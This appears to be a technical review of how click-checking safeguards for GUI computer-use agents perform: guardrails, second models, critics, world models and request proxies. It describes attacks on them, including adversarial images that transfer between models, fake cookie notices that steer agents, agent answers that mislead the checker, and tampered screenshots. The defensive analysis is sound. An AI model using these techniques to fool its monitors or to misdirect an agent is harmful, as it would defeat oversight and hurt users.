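Researchers have built and tested three ways for a checker to get its own observation: examining the picture under the click, having another model locate the target, and looking at the screen that follows. What their results mean depends on where the wrong clicks came from. An agent's proposal counts as a first approval, so a check's miss rate on the agent's own wrong clicks is a joint miss rate. If researchers make up the wrong clicks, for example by choosing other points on a screenshot, they measure only how accurate the check is alone.

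### One check on the picture, one on the reasoning

In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu and colleagues built a guardrail that sits between the agent and the mouse. For each click, it receives the screenshot, the coordinates and the agent's written reasoning, and runs two classifiers.

The image channel crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click point. An image encoder turns the square into a list of numbers, and the program finds the closest match among reference pictures. Some of these show permitted controls, such as a green "Save" button, and others show restricted ones, such as a red "Delete All" button. The text channel does the same with the agent's reasoning, using reference sentences about safe and dangerous actions. The click goes ahead only if both channels permit it.

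The two encoders are small, with 120 million parameters in total, and together take about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre GPU. The agent's own model takes between 200 milliseconds and tens of seconds, so a developer could run this check on every click with little added delay.

The two channels use different evidence, but the text channel checks text the agent wrote, so when the agent misreads an icon, that text repeats the error. In two of the eight test cases on a mock security dashboard, the agent's reasoning described a routine action while its coordinates pointed at a button for resetting credentials. The text channel permitted both clicks and only the image channel blocked them, so the guardrail has one useful channel against a misread icon.

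The image channel has a different gap, because it never receives the agent's intention. It can detect that the click point looks like something on the restricted list, but not that it is the wrong control for the task. If the list includes bin icons, the channel blocks every click on one, even when the user wants to delete something, and if it doesn't, the mistaken click on the landlord's message goes through.

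### Simulated wrong clicks on real screenshots

For their largest test, Liu and colleagues took 260 screenshots from ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark for finding elements in professional programs. They simulated one correct click and three wrong ones on each screenshot, which gave 1,040 cases. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Rule | Wrong clicks blocked | Correct clicks allowed | F1 |
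|---|---|---|---|
| Image channel alone | 83.1% | 88.8% | 0.889 |
| Image channel, plus a text veto | 87.4% | 88.8% | 0.915 |
| Both channels must match | 69.9% | 71.5% | 0.779 |
| Block every click | 100% | 0% | 0.857 |

With the text veto, the guardrail missed 98 of the 780 wrong clicks, or 12.6%. The image channel alone missed 132, so the text channel caught about a quarter of those.

The F1 scores are inflated because three quarters of the clicks were wrong. A rule that blocks every click scores 0.857, not far below the image channel. In ordinary use, most clicks are correct. If 50 of 1,000 clicks were wrong, the guardrail would stop 44 of them at the rates in the table but also block about 106 correct ones.

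It is hard to say how independent the two channels were, because Liu and colleagues don't give the miss rate of the text test used for the veto. Without it, nobody can compare the 12.6% with the rate expected under independence. Liu and colleagues do report that the text channel disagreed with the right answer on 24.2% of the correct clicks, or about 63. But the version with the text veto blocked only 29 correct clicks in total, so it must have used a stricter text test.

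The way the errors were simulated is a bigger problem. The image channel was least accurate in Premiere, Blender and PowerPoint, at 75%, which is also what a rule that blocks everything would score. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between crops of small toolbar icons in these programs and random crops. This suggests that many of the simulated errors were at random places on the screen, where the crop may show empty space or half a button. Real agent errors are often clicks on a complete, ordinary-looking control next to the right one. The two channels' joint miss rate of 12.6% was therefore measured on simulated errors, and the rate on an agent's own errors could be much higher.

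### Buttons that look the same

Another test used 20 cases with plain grey buttons labelled "Send", "Confirm", "Open", "Submit" or "Run". Only the reasoning distinguished the ten dangerous cases from the ten safe ones. For example, one "Send" button came with reasoning about sending stolen API keys and another with reasoning about a weekly status update. The image channel flagged none of the dangerous clicks (F1 of 0), while the text channel got all 20 cases right (F1 of 1.0). The veto rule caught every dangerous click, whereas requiring both channels to object would have caught none.

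The design of the cases made this result very likely. The buttons were identical, so the pictures contained no information about danger, and the reasoning openly described a crime. An agent that had misread a button would instead write something innocent. There were also only ten dangerous cases, so even with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the channels cover complementary threats, and their results support this. The image channel detects dangerous-looking targets, and the text channel detects dangerous intentions. But checks that cover different dangers don't provide redundancy, so a developer who wants redundancy against misread icons needs two checks that can each detect them.

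### The reference lists

The guardrail also depends on lists that somebody has to write. Its basic text list has ten dangerous and ten safe sentences. Liu and colleagues tested it on 13 scenarios from OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks, where it blocked all seven harmful actions and two of the six safe ones. When they doubled the text list, the guardrail blocked three of the safe actions. Only one of the harmful actions was a true mismatch, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but hit "Install Now". The guardrail blocked the others because the buttons looked dangerous.

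Reference lists worked much better when they came from the same collection as the instructions being checked. Liu and colleagues classified 99 harmful and 100 harmless OS-Harm instructions, using all the others as the reference list for each one. This caught 95 of the harmful instructions and allowed 98 of the harmless ones. A list made from a different collection of attacks blocked every harmless instruction. For a mail program, the developer would need reference pictures of that program's own bin and archive box, and would have to update them whenever the design changed.

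### Asking a second model when the first one wavers

Phoulady and Phoulady's GroundCascade doesn't block clicks. It compares several answers to the same request and returns one of them. To measure how far apart two answers *a* and *b* are on a screen of width *W* and height *H*, it uses

*d*(*a*, *b*) = max( |*a*ₓ − *b*ₓ| / *W*, |*a*ᵧ − *b*ᵧ| / *H* )

so a distance of 0.01 means that the points are within 1% of the screen's width and 1% of its height. The procedure has three stages:

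1. The first model looks for the target on the full screen, then again in an enlarged crop around its first answer. If the two answers are within 0.01 of each other, GroundCascade returns the answer from the crop and stops.
2. Otherwise, a second model also looks twice. If the two models' crop answers are within 0.04, GroundCascade returns the one from the model whose own two answers were closer together. If they are further apart but the full-screen answers are within 0.005, it returns that model's full-screen answer.
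3. If neither test succeeds, a final call looks at a crop that contains all the earlier answers. The crop has no marks on it, so the model has no proposed answer to confirm.

The threshold of 0.04 allows a horizontal gap of 58 pixels on a window 1,440 pixels wide, but the archive box and the bin in the mailbox example are only 40 pixels apart. If one model chose the archive box and the other the bin, GroundCascade would treat the answers as agreeing. This rule helps to choose between rough locations, but a safety check should instead compare the elements under the two points. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 60 wrong answers came from this agreement test. In 26 of those cases, at least one of the earlier answers had been right.

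### What the second model added

The table shows the accuracy of the better single model with two looks and of the full GroundCascade system. The last two columns show the gain from stage 2 alone. In the first of these, GroundCascade chose which requests to send to the second model; in the second, the same number of calls went to randomly chosen requests.

| Test | One model | GroundCascade | Stage 2, chosen requests | Stage 2, random requests |
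|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 82.67% | 85.33% | +1.52 points | +0.28 points |
| OSWorld-G-Refined | 86.08% | 88.43% | +1.96 points | +0.22 points |
| UI-Vision | 69.72% | 72.20% | +2.56 points | +0.69 points |

The full system gained 2.35 to 2.66 points and used about 2.4 to 2.7 model calls per request, compared with almost four if it consulted both models every time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the final call corrected 27 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, but on UI-Vision it corrected 70 and made 75 wrong.

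Adding the second model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved the result on UI-Vision even though it scored 64.1% alone, compared with 69.7% for Qwen3.6-27B. It must have been right on some requests that the stronger model got wrong. Adding more views from one model was less useful. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the MVP method with four views from the first model scored 82.67%, the same as two views.

### Errors that both looks repeat

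GroundCascade's first stage in effect runs one model on the screen twice and compares its answers. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the main model was wrong on 274 requests after both runs. Its answers differed enough on 157 of these to trigger the second model. On the other 117, the answers were stable, so GroundCascade returned a wrong location without any further check. These 117 errors are half of the full system's remaining errors.

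Calculated from the published counts, the correlation between the two looks' failures is 0.61. The full-screen look was wrong on 416 requests, the crop on 274, and both on 232. If the failures were independent, both would have been wrong on about 72. In 113 of the 232 cases, the two wrong answers were within 1% of each other, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

Part of this dependence arises because the first answer determines where the crop is placed. In 43 of the 117 stable errors, the target was completely outside the crop, so the second look could not find it. In 72, the target was inside, but the model still chose the wrong place. A developer who used the comparison as a veto would stop 57% of the wrong clicks and interrupt 18% of the correct ones.

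Phoulady and Phoulady found that the distance between two answers is better at separating wrong clicks from correct ones when the answers come from different models. With one model looking twice, the answers were farther apart for a randomly chosen wrong click than for a randomly chosen correct one about 72% of the time. With the second answer coming from another model, this rose to 81%. Both models came from the same developer, so even a related model can add information that a second look does not.

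The second model would not necessarily have corrected the 117 stable errors. When Phoulady and Phoulady also ran it on the requests that normally stop at the first stage, the total number of correct answers fell by six. The second model may have repeated the errors, or it may have found the right element but been overruled because the first model's wrong answers were more stable.

### Does the second model's developer matter?

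On ScreenSpot-Pro, Phoulady and Phoulady used Indeed-UI-32B as the main model and the smaller Indeed-UI-8B as the second. They also tried replacing the second model with KV-Ground-8B, which came from other developers. Both small models score about 80% alone. The system reached 85.33% with Indeed-UI-8B and 85.01% with KV-Ground-8B, a difference of five requests out of 1,581.

The two developers may have started from the same base model, so this result may not show that a different family brings no benefit. Phoulady and Phoulady don't name the base models. One catalogue lists a smaller relative of KV-Ground as *KV Ground 4B BaseQw3vl*, which suggests that it was built on Qwen3-VL. That doesn't establish the base of the 8B version, let alone of Indeed-UI. If both tested models were built on Qwen3-VL, the experiment compared two members of one family.

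The scores would be weak evidence even if the bases were known. They count correct final answers, which also depend on the selection rule, and the second model was used only when the first gave inconsistent answers. A model from another family might differ most from the first on the errors the first makes consistently, and those cases were never passed to the second model.

### Comparing the screen before and after

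Qian's VisCritic receives screenshots from before and after an action, the action itself, and the user's task. An image encoder divides both screenshots into patches and describes each patch in numbers. VisCritic subtracts the two descriptions, gives most weight to the patches that changed most, and estimates the probability that the action succeeded. If the estimate is below 0.5, the agent can retry or go back.

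Qian trained one critic and attached it to four different agents. The table shows average success over four interactive benchmarks. Success is measured by correct steps in one benchmark and by completed tasks in the other three.

| Agent | Alone | With the best other critic tested | With VisCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 16.8% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| ShowUI | 22.8% | 25.0% | 27.4% |
| CogAgent | 20.7% | – | 23.6% |
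| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.2% | 31.0% | 32.6% |

The critic helped every agent, and Qian did not have to adapt it to any of them. The other critics achieved between half and nearly all of the same gain, so most of it came from having a critic at all. These agents are much weaker than current ones, which may make different errors.

In a separate experiment that is more informative about the encoding link, Qian gave three critics the same final stages but different descriptions of how the screen had changed. The text-based critic had an F1 of 0.66, the one using raw pixel differences 0.71, and VisCritic 0.85. The text critic did worst on purely visual changes, such as an icon switching state. Putting a screen into words can therefore remove evidence that a check needs, even though it helps when the words come from a reliable source.

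On AndroidWorld, a test with phone apps, VisCritic was right 87.1% of the time when it judged that an action had succeeded. It recognised 83.4% of the successful actions, so it wrongly rejected about one in six. Its miss rate, the share of failed actions it approves, can't be calculated from these figures without knowing how often the agent succeeds. If half of the agent's actions succeed, the miss rate is about 12%, and if three quarters succeed, it is about 37%. Qian doesn't report how often the critic approves a wrong click caused by the agent misreading an icon.

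The training data also covers small differences poorly. Qian made many of the negative examples by pairing an action with a screenshot from another task or replacing the action with a random one. Those mismatches are usually much larger than the difference between archiving a message and deleting it, which may show only in the small "Moved to bin" notice. Qian warns that VisCritic can miss fine changes in text, such as a counter that goes from 3 to 4.

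Running the critic after each action adds only 66 milliseconds per step, although the default version needs a vision model with about six billion parameters. A smaller model takes 35 milliseconds and lowers the F1 score to 0.80.

### Predicting the next screen

A check can also predict what should follow an action and compare the prediction with what happens. A model that makes such predictions is called a world model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, trained one on 1.85 million recorded steps, mostly from phones. It doesn't draw the next screen. It predicts the list of numbers **ẑ** that an image encoder would produce for that screen, and compares it with the encoding **z** of the real one:

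surprise = 1 − cos(**ẑ**, **z**)

The score is zero if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. A decision takes about 17 milliseconds. Some earlier world models write out the next screen as code and then need another model to judge whether it matches. In the same test, two of these earlier models took over 90 seconds per prediction and were less accurate.

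Zhang and colleagues built a test with 222 login screens, each of which appears twice. In one case, the screen follows an action that normally leads to it, such as tapping "Sign in". In the other, it replaces the real result of an unrelated action, such as tapping "View order". Any check that looks only at the final screen must give both cases the same score.

The world model gave the wrong transition the higher score in 219 of the 222 pairs. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong transition scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.987. That was close to the scores of the strongest general-purpose models in the test, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (0.995) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (0.988). Three people who judged 40 of the examples averaged 0.958.

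However, an unexpected screen isn't always a sign of harm, since a notification can also produce one. Zhang and colleagues found that the score distinguished harmful surprises from harmless ones no better than chance (AUC 0.513). A small classifier trained on the direction of the difference between **ẑ** and **z** reached 0.953, but it needed labelled examples.

The world model is much less suited to catching the misread bin, where the agent deletes a message it meant to archive. The model receives the click that the agent made, and clicking a bin normally deletes a message, so the deletion matches what the model should predict and the surprise is low. The check only detects abnormal responses to a click, and the mail program is responding normally. To catch this error, a developer would have to predict the result of the intended action by giving the model the agent's intention to archive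 the message.

Small icons are also difficult for the model because it shrinks every screen to 224 by 448 pixels. On a 1,440-pixel window, the archive box and the bin would be about six pixels apart, less than the width of one of the encoder's 14-pixel patches. In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved the recorded touch by 5% of the screen. The prediction from the original touch was closer to the real result than the prediction from the moved touch in only 62% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

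Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of an agent's own errors the model would miss. An AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, so a developer would still have to choose a threshold and measure its misses and false alarms.

### An agent that checks itself

VeriGUI, the agent in *Don't Act Blindly*, changes the route the least, because the same model chooses an action and then checks it by comparing the action's expected effect with the next screenshot. The model classifies the result as either success or no change.

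The training teaches VeriGUI that actions can fail. In 30% of the examples, the history lists an action as taken, but the screen is from before that action. In a later reward stage, the model earns 1 point for a correct verdict, and loses half a point for overlooking a success or 2 points for claiming a success that didn't happen. For the smaller version of VeriGUI, training on successful actions alone reduced the share of correct recoveries from 35.0% to 29.7%. Including the failures raised it to 45.5%, and the reward stage raised it to 51.1%.

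The table compares the larger version with other models on similar test cases, in which an action has left the screen unchanged.

| Model | Repeats the failed action | Chooses the correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from which VeriGUI-7B was trained | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% |

VeriGUI-7B recovers more often than the others, but still fails in nearly half of the cases. It completed 25.1% of live phone tasks in AndroidWorld, compared with 14.9% for its base model. That gain comes from the whole training programme, so it doesn't measure the effect of the self-check alone. The extra text raised the time per step from 1.3 to 2.4 seconds.

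Actions that leave the screen unchanged are a common problem. *Don't Act Blindly* cites a study of 1,265 task runs in which repeated, ineffective actions caused 72.3% of the failures. These errors are often less dangerous than others because they leave the user's data unchanged. If an agent clicks the bin when it should archive a message, the screen does change, and VeriGUI could treat the message's disappearance as proof that it had been archived.

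The robustness test doesn't cover such cases. *Don't Act Blindly* acknowledges this for unintended navigation and other failures that change the screen. The test also measures recovery rather than failures the self-check missed. An agent can recognise a failure and still choose the wrong next action, so the 52.5% is weak evidence of how often the self-check was wrong.

### Which links differed

The table compares each check with the agent's own route to its proposal. For GroundCascade, the comparison is with the first model's full-screen look.

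| Check | Source of evidence | Encoding | Perception | Selection | Joint misses reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, image channel | Same screenshot | Small crop | Different model | Reference pictures, without the task | 12.6% with the text veto, on simulated errors |
| Guardrail, text channel | The agent's reasoning | Text | The agent's own | Reference sentences | As above |
| GroundCascade, second look | Same screenshot | Enlarged crop | Same model | Same model | Enough counts to calculate them |
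| GroundCascade, second model | Same screenshot | Full screen and crop | Different model, perhaps the same base | Different model, perhaps the same base | No |
| VisCritic | Adds the next screen | Differences between patches | Different vision model | Separately trained critic | No |
| World model | Adds the next screen | Strongly reduced screen | Different model | None, because it doesn't receive the task | No |
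| VeriGUI | Adds the next screen | Same as the agent's | Same model | Same model | No |

None of these checks reads the page structure. They use only pixels or text that the agent wrote after looking at pixels. The most direct experiments therefore omit the route most likely to contradict a misread drawing, which is looking up the button's name.

The rows also don't show which change helps most. VisCritic changes the evidence, the encoding and the model together. Qian's comparison of three critics isolates only the encoding, and VeriGUI changes only the evidence but uses a different test.

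Phoulady and Phoulady could measure shared errors without running any new models. They scored their three ScreenSpot-Pro models separately, so they have each model's answers to the same 1,581 requests and could count how often both models in each pair chose the same wrong element. If the developers disclosed their base models, they could also check whether models with the same base share more errors on real software screens.

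## Tests with deliberately misleading screens

Rates measured on honest errors don't carry over to attacks, because an attacker looks for the screens on which both checks fail. In Littlewood and Miller's notation, the joint miss rate for honest errors is an average, whereas an attacker who can try out many screens gets the largest value among the screens they are able to produce, a set *R*:

honest errors: E[θ_A(*X*)θ_B(*X*)]

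attack: max θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*), over all *x* in *R*

The set *R* depends on what the attacker controls. An advertiser can change a banner, and a site's owner can change the whole page. Malicious software on the user's computer may be able to alter the screenshot so that it differs from what the screen displayed.

### Images made to fool one model

Slightly changing an image's pixels can make a vision-language model misread it, even when a person notices nothing important. Finding such a change usually requires access to the model's internals, which commercial vendors don't provide. Attackers therefore develop the image on a model that anyone can download and hope the image also fools the target, an effect researchers call transfer. If transfer is rare, a checker from a different model family should catch an image made to fool the agent.

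The best-known support for this hope comes from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made image jailbreaks, which are images that get a model to help with harmful requests, and tested them on more than 40 open models. Each image worked on the model it was made for but hardly at all on most others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. The images partly worked on very close relatives, such as three models that differed from the original only in extra training data. On those three, a rating of how harmful and helpful the answers were rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, while on the original it reached about 87.5%.

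In the same study, Schaeffer and colleagues also optimised single images against groups of eight models at once. Each image worked on all eight, and finding it took about as many steps as finding an image for one model. If an agent and its checker both run on open models, an attacker can probably target them together with little extra effort. The fact that such images rarely transfer to other models protects the checker only if the attacker has neither the checker's model nor a very similar one.

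### Why some deceptions transfer and others don't

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offered an explanation for the failures. They consider a model that turns an input *x* into an internal representation φ(*x*), a long list of numbers, and then into an answer:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*)

where *w* holds the weights given to those numbers. A second model may compute exactly the same answers from a rotated version of the representation. Any change to the input then does the same harm to both models. A change δ made directly to the representation does harm *w* · δ in the first model but *w* · (*Q*δ) in the second, where *Q* describes the rotation. For the attack that does the most harm to the first model, the ratio of the two harms is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. With a random rotation in *H* dimensions, its average size is about

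√(2 / (π*H*))

or 1.2% when *H* is 4,096. The harm to the second model is also as likely to go in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture reaches many vision-language models in much the same way as δ. Each model has its own adapter, which converts the image encoder's output into numbers that go straight into the language model. Text is a shared input, so deceptive text should transfer between models better than deceptive images. In their tests on 16 vision-language models, text jailbreaks made on two models succeeded up to 100% of the time on some of the others but failed completely on some. Image jailbreaks transferred only when the models' internal representations were closely aligned.

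This suggests that a second model family gives more protection against pixel noise than against misleading text. An attacker can write a false "Accept cookies" notice without knowing any model's internals, and two models that read well will both read it the same way. Gupta and colleagues did not test this directly, because they typed their text into the prompt instead of drawing it on a screen.

### Transfer in newer tests

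Two later tests on agents also found that attacks transfer better between related models than between unrelated ones. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), images made on one model succeeded 81.2–93.5% of the time against others of the same lineage and 4.5–23.8% of the time against models from different families. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) found moderate transfer between UI-TARS-7B-DPO and OS-Atlas-Base-7B, and almost none to or from LLaVA-1.5-13B. UI-TARS and OS-Atlas both started from Qwen2-VL-7B, despite their different names. If a developer paired them, an attacker could exploit the weakness they share.

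Even at the low rates, an attacker could succeed by trying many images. If each new image had an independent 4.5% chance of fooling the second model, an attacker with fifty images would have a 90% chance that at least one worked.

Commercial models have done worse in several tests. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used only the image encoder CLIP as a stand-in for the target models and tried to make each target see something specific. The comparison column gives the range for four earlier methods.

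| Target | Earlier methods | Attack made on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–9% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 4–10% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | – | 54% |

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transferable image jailbreaks, which Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't find. The 2026 paper attributes the earlier failures to images that were fitted too closely to the stand-in model. The earlier attacks may therefore have failed as much because they were weak as because the models differed.

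Attacks still transfer less easily to commercial models than between open ones. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found direct transfer to commercial models less effective and used several stand-in models together for its commercial tests. In *ADVEDM* (2025), which studied models that control robots, the success of two attacks fell by about 20% and 30% against an unknown commercial model but remained considerable. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) found GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 vulnerable too, but its attack altered the question as well as the image, and an advertiser can't change a checker's instructions.

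The high and low figures come from different tasks. In the commercial tests, a model mostly had to say what an image showed, and the attacker could alter the whole image. The web-agent attack had to make a model select one particular target on a page. Nobody has published how often a banner that misleads a current agent also misleads a current checker from another company, which is the rate a developer needs.

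Asking the same model a second question gives even less protection. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) presents altered images that each fool the vision model Florence-2 in four tasks: detecting an object, locating it, captioning the image and labelling a region. If a checker describes the icon before it learns the agent's intention, that intention can't bias the description, but an image like these would still make the description wrong. In a preliminary trial, some of the images also made GPT-4V mistake cats for dogs.

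### Two checks against a fake cookie notice

Foerster and colleagues cited Schaeffer's results on transfer when they added two checks to CaMeL-NOVA, their agent whose planner never sees the screen. An attacker can't add actions to the plan, but a false report about the screen can send the agent down the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Their main example is a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, which exploits the step for handling cookie notices found in nearly every browsing plan.

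UI-TARS-1.5-7B read the screen for the agent. In the page-structure check, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 received the DOM, the proposed coordinates and the instruction, and was asked to flag mismatches. In the other check, OpenAI's GPT-5 received the screenshot, UI-TARS's answer and the instruction. An objection from either check stopped the task.

The two checks faced different versions of the attack, with ten runs each. The page-structure check faced a standard Google banner, for which the advertiser supplies only an image and a link. The GPT-5 check faced an HTML5 banner, for which the advertiser also writes the code. Both checks then ran on 17 harmless tasks.

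| Result | Page-structure check | Second vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Harmless tasks flagged | 4 of 17 (23.5%) | 3 of 17 (17.6%) |
| Harmless tasks flagged, browser only | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

With only ten runs, six detections are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. The false alarms are totals over up to five attempts at each task, so a single attempt would produce fewer. On the first attempt at the eight browser tasks, the page-structure check raised no false alarms and the GPT-5 check raised two.

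Some attacks failed for a reason unrelated to the checks. A standard banner can't contain a real button, so a plan that searched the page structure only for buttons found nothing to click in the advertisement. The published account doesn't make clear whether such runs count as detections, but it does suggest the simple precaution of searching for a particular type of control whenever the task allows it.

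With GPT-5 checking, token use rose from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent. The published prices show that this setup also ran the page-structure check, so the increase covers both checks. The cost of the 17 tasks rose from $5.40 to $18.37, excluding UI-TARS, which ran locally.

These results show how each check failed, but they don't provide a joint miss rate because Foerster and colleagues didn't report how both checks judged the same attacks. Google's standard banner sits in a frame marked "Advertisement", and Claude could see that label in the page structure. With an HTML5 banner, the attacker could write part of the page structure, and a cookie frame replaced the label. The page structure, supposedly a separate source from the picture, then supported the same deception.

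GPT-5 instead had trouble telling fake cookie notices from real ones. The two look much alike, and only the fake notice's position inside an advertisement reveals that it is fake. Making the check more suspicious caused it to reject real notices. All but one of the false alarms from the two checks were of this kind. In the exception, Claude mistook a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay. Changing the threshold would only trade missed attacks for false alarms. To reduce both, the check would need better evidence of who supplied each part of the page.

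### An answer written to persuade the checker

Foerster and colleagues also built an attack that used altered pixels. The task was again to browse the natural products database, this time starting on a medical website with a banner at the top. The banner looked like random noise, but it made UI-TARS click a link to a particular drug instead and explain that the drug counted as a natural product.

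The click landed on a real link outside the banner. The link's name in the page structure was normal, and the explanation fitted the task. GPT-5 approved the click even though Foerster and colleagues had set the check to favour security and accept many false alarms. They show that the attack can work, but they give only one example and no success rate.

The altered image only had to mislead UI-TARS, whose written answer then misled GPT-5, so the image did not have to transfer to GPT-5. Low transfer rates between distinct families offer little protection when the checker's job is to judge the first model's answer. A checker that looked for the natural products link on its own, without seeing UI-TARS's answer, might have found the right one and exposed the mismatch. To defeat that checker, the attacker would need an image that misleads both models towards the same link. Foerster and colleagues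 did not test such a checker, and they left attacks on several models at once to future work.

The fixed plan still limited the possible damage, because the agent couldn't take an action outside the plan, whatever the screen showed. One misdirected search for a common element, such as a cookie notice, is enough to redirect the agent to another site. Diverting a payment requires a plan that already includes a payment, a logged-in user, and at least two false readings that fit together, such as those of the recipient's field and the confirm button.

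### Checking the request instead of the screen

A click on a web page usually causes the browser to send a request to a server, and the request names the operation more exactly than any icon. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, check that request. Their system, COBRA, works in four steps:

1. Before the agent sees any page, a planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from site descriptions that the user has approved.
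2. The planner attaches limits to each branch, such as the sites it may contact, the operations it may perform and the values it may send.
3. A vision model reads the screen during the run. Ordinary code compares its reports with the limits for the current branch.
4. Two proxies, programs that all outgoing traffic must pass through, block any request that breaks the limits. One handles web requests. The other handles calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which services offer named tools to agents.

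For example, if the limits allow $40 in a request's price field, the proxy blocks a request with $80 in it. No model has to look at the page to make that decision.

Suppose the landlord's message is open in a webmail program, and the plan permits the request that archives a message. If the agent clicks the bin, the browser tries to send a delete request, and the proxy blocks it no matter how many models mistook the bin for an archive box. Zingrillo and colleagues designed COBRA against attacks and didn't test it on icons that models misread without an attack, but the mechanism should work for both.

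STEER-Bench, a benchmark written for these tests, has 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to medicine doses. It yields 199 attack cases, 74 of which also run on agents without COBRA's special features.

| Agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| One model that reads, plans and acts | 94.4% of 74 cases |
| Planner that never sees the screen, without limits | 89.5% of 74 cases |
| COBRA | 0% of 199 cases |

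Isolating the planner barely reduced the success of these attacks, because they were designed to steer the agent within its plan. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the protection that each group of attacks targeted, 87.6% succeeded, which shows that the attacks were workable and that the limits stopped them. The comparison doesn't include the two redundancy checks from the earlier study, so it can't show how much better COBRA performs than they do.

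COBRA kept 97% of the usefulness of the isolated-planner baseline on harmless cases and raised four false alarms in 138. Writing the limits added about 9% to token use in the main configuration, far less than the two extra checks had added. The 97% is relative to that baseline, not to a strong ordinary agent. On 361 everyday computer tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% by itself and 38.8% when it did both jobs within COBRA. The loss comes mainly from planning without seeing the screen.

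### What the request leaves out

How tightly COBRA can limit an agent depends on its descriptions of each site's operations. Without them, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts, so it usually can't allow archiving but block deleting, because both requests go to the same site. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on WASP, an independently written benchmark of attacks on web agents. Of the 19 request-level attacks, COBRA without descriptions blocked the five that contacted another site, and the other 14 succeeded. With descriptions, it blocked all 19.

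Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool that can draft them by exploring a site, but the drafts covered every necessary operation for only 18 of 25 tasks in one test and 18 of 26 in another. Someone then has to review each draft and keep it up to date.

Some harmful effects never appear in the request. A shop's checkout may send item numbers without the total, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement may display a false one. Two comments sent to the same address can differ only in whether their words are offensive. A compromised server can also do something harmful in response to a normal call. The proxies don't cover desktop programs that write files directly or send email through a mail protocol. If the landlord's message were open in such a program, the deletion might never pass through the proxy.

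The 0% therefore describes attacks that change something the proxies can observe. Four benchmarks by other researchers contained 1,312 attacks, and COBRA stopped all 1,259 that were within its stated scope. STEER-Bench is weaker evidence because COBRA's designers also wrote its attacks. Their attacker knows how COBRA works but cannot see or adapt to the plan for a particular task. An independent team with more freedom might find a harmful request that stays within the limits.

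COBRA also has a single point of failure in the planner. If the planner misinterprets the request and permits deletion when the user wanted to archive, the proxy will enforce the wrong limit. This error is easier to review than a misread icon because the limits are written down before the agent acts.

### When both routes receive one altered screenshot

The attacks on web pages change what the screen displays. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the screenshot after it is taken. The software that runs the agent passes screenshots from the display to the model, so if an attacker compromises that software, the model may see a screen that was never displayed.

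Liu and colleagues' demonstration used the mock security dashboard from their guardrail tests. The altered screenshot swapped the "Acknowledge Alert" and "Admin: Reset Credentials" buttons, so a model that chose the harmless button would return the coordinates of the dangerous one. When they clicked those coordinates on the real screen, the dialog for resetting credentials opened. They didn't include a model in the demonstration, but any model that read the altered screenshot correctly would have made the same choice.

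More accurate perception can't help if the checker receives the same altered image. The checker would also see "Acknowledge Alert" at the click point, and reading the label more accurately would make it more certain to approve. A person looking at the image would approve too. Asking the checker to describe the image first wouldn't help, because it would accurately describe the altered image.

A log of the click and the screenshot that the model received would look normal too, because it would show a sensible click on a harmless button. Liu and colleagues point out that an investigator could see the discrepancy only if the log also contained an authentic screenshot taken directly from the display.

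Before the click, a checker needs such a separate image, captured by software that the agent's own program can't alter. It can then compare the area around the click point in both images. Requiring the whole screen to match exactly would be too strict, since a clock or an animation may change between captures. In the dashboard example, the words on the button would differ, and simple code could detect this without a model. A page-structure lookup could also reveal the real button, provided the answer doesn't pass through the compromised software.

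The image channel of Liu and colleagues' own guardrail can catch the exchange only if the cropped image it checks comes from the real display. They also exclude attackers who craft a picture to fool the guardrail's image encoder. This exclusion matters because attacks developed on similar encoders have also worked against commercial models.

Separate capture protects only the path between the display and the model. A fake cookie notice looks the same in both captures because the page displays it. If the attacker controls the operating system, both captures may be false, so the second would have to come from outside the computer, for instance from hardware that records the signal to the monitor.
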